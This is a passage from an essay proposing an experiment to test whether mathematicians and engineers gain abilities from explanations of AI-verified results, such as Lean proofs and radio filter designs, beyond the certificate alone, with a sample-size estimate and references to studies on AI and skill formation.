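With only four players, some of the improvement may have come from luck or from practice with an unusual type of puzzle. A research team also had to find the concepts and suitable examples before anyone could learn them. In mathematics, this work would be part of digestion, and the study doesn't show that it would be as easy there. But the study does show that an expert who can't explain a machine's answer today may be able to explain it later, even if the machine's output includes no explanation in words.

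### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested experts who had a fully verified result and no explanation of it. The students and programmers were new to the material and had minutes or hours to learn it. The grandmasters were experts, but a strong move, unlike a verified theorem, has no proof that they could examine, change and recheck.

In most of these experiments, the people without AI had to find the answers themselves, so they got more practice as well as more understanding, and either could explain why they did better. To find out how much an explanation helps someone who already knows a result has been verified, researchers would have to give everyone the same verified result and give only some of them the reasons.

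Researchers could do this with professional mathematicians, using short, unpublished theorems that are new to them but not much harder than the one about sums of two squares. For each theorem, the participants would get the statement, a Lean proof accepted by several kernels, and a computer for experiments. For half of the theorems, they would also get a two-page explanation of why the result holds. They would have the same two hours either way, so reading the explanation would leave less time for experiments.

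Participants would then try to prove a more general theorem, adapt the result to a changed problem, and find a counterexample that shows why one of the assumptions is necessary. The researchers would also ask them to referee several short arguments, a few of which misused the same idea, without telling them that any were flawed. The researchers would know the right answers in advance, and Lean could check most of the proofs.

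It would also be worth asking participants to explain the result aloud. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for companies whose AI systems do much of their research. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, its development would stop until they could. An oral examination alone wouldn't be enough for the experiment, since somebody might explain the result fluently and still miss an error in a colleague's argument.

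Half of the mathematicians should have an AI assistant during the test, because most would have one at work. The experiment would then show whether the explanation gives people abilities that the certificate doesn't, and how much of that difference remains when they can ask an assistant. The assistant might work out its own explanation from the Lean proof within minutes, in which case the missing two pages would matter very little.

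The experiment wouldn't need to be large. Suppose each mathematician works on one theorem with an explanation and one without, in random order, and that people who do well on one tend to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.5). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 34 mathematicians with the assistant and 34 without. They would also have to watch the group without the assistant, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

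Repeating the test a month later would show whether the benefit of an explanation lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects learning, identifies a related gap in the evidence and argues that researchers could close it with existing instruments. It may be harder to persuade 68 mathematicians to take part for several days.

A similar experiment could test engineers on patterned radio filters. All of them would get the layout, the specification and the test records, and some would also get an explanation of which parts of the metal act as coils and capacitors. The researchers would then describe a hundred proposed uses, some outside the conditions in which the filter works, and count how many of the unsuitable uses each engineer caught. The results would replace the invented 80% and 20% with measured numbers, at least for one kind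 of filter.
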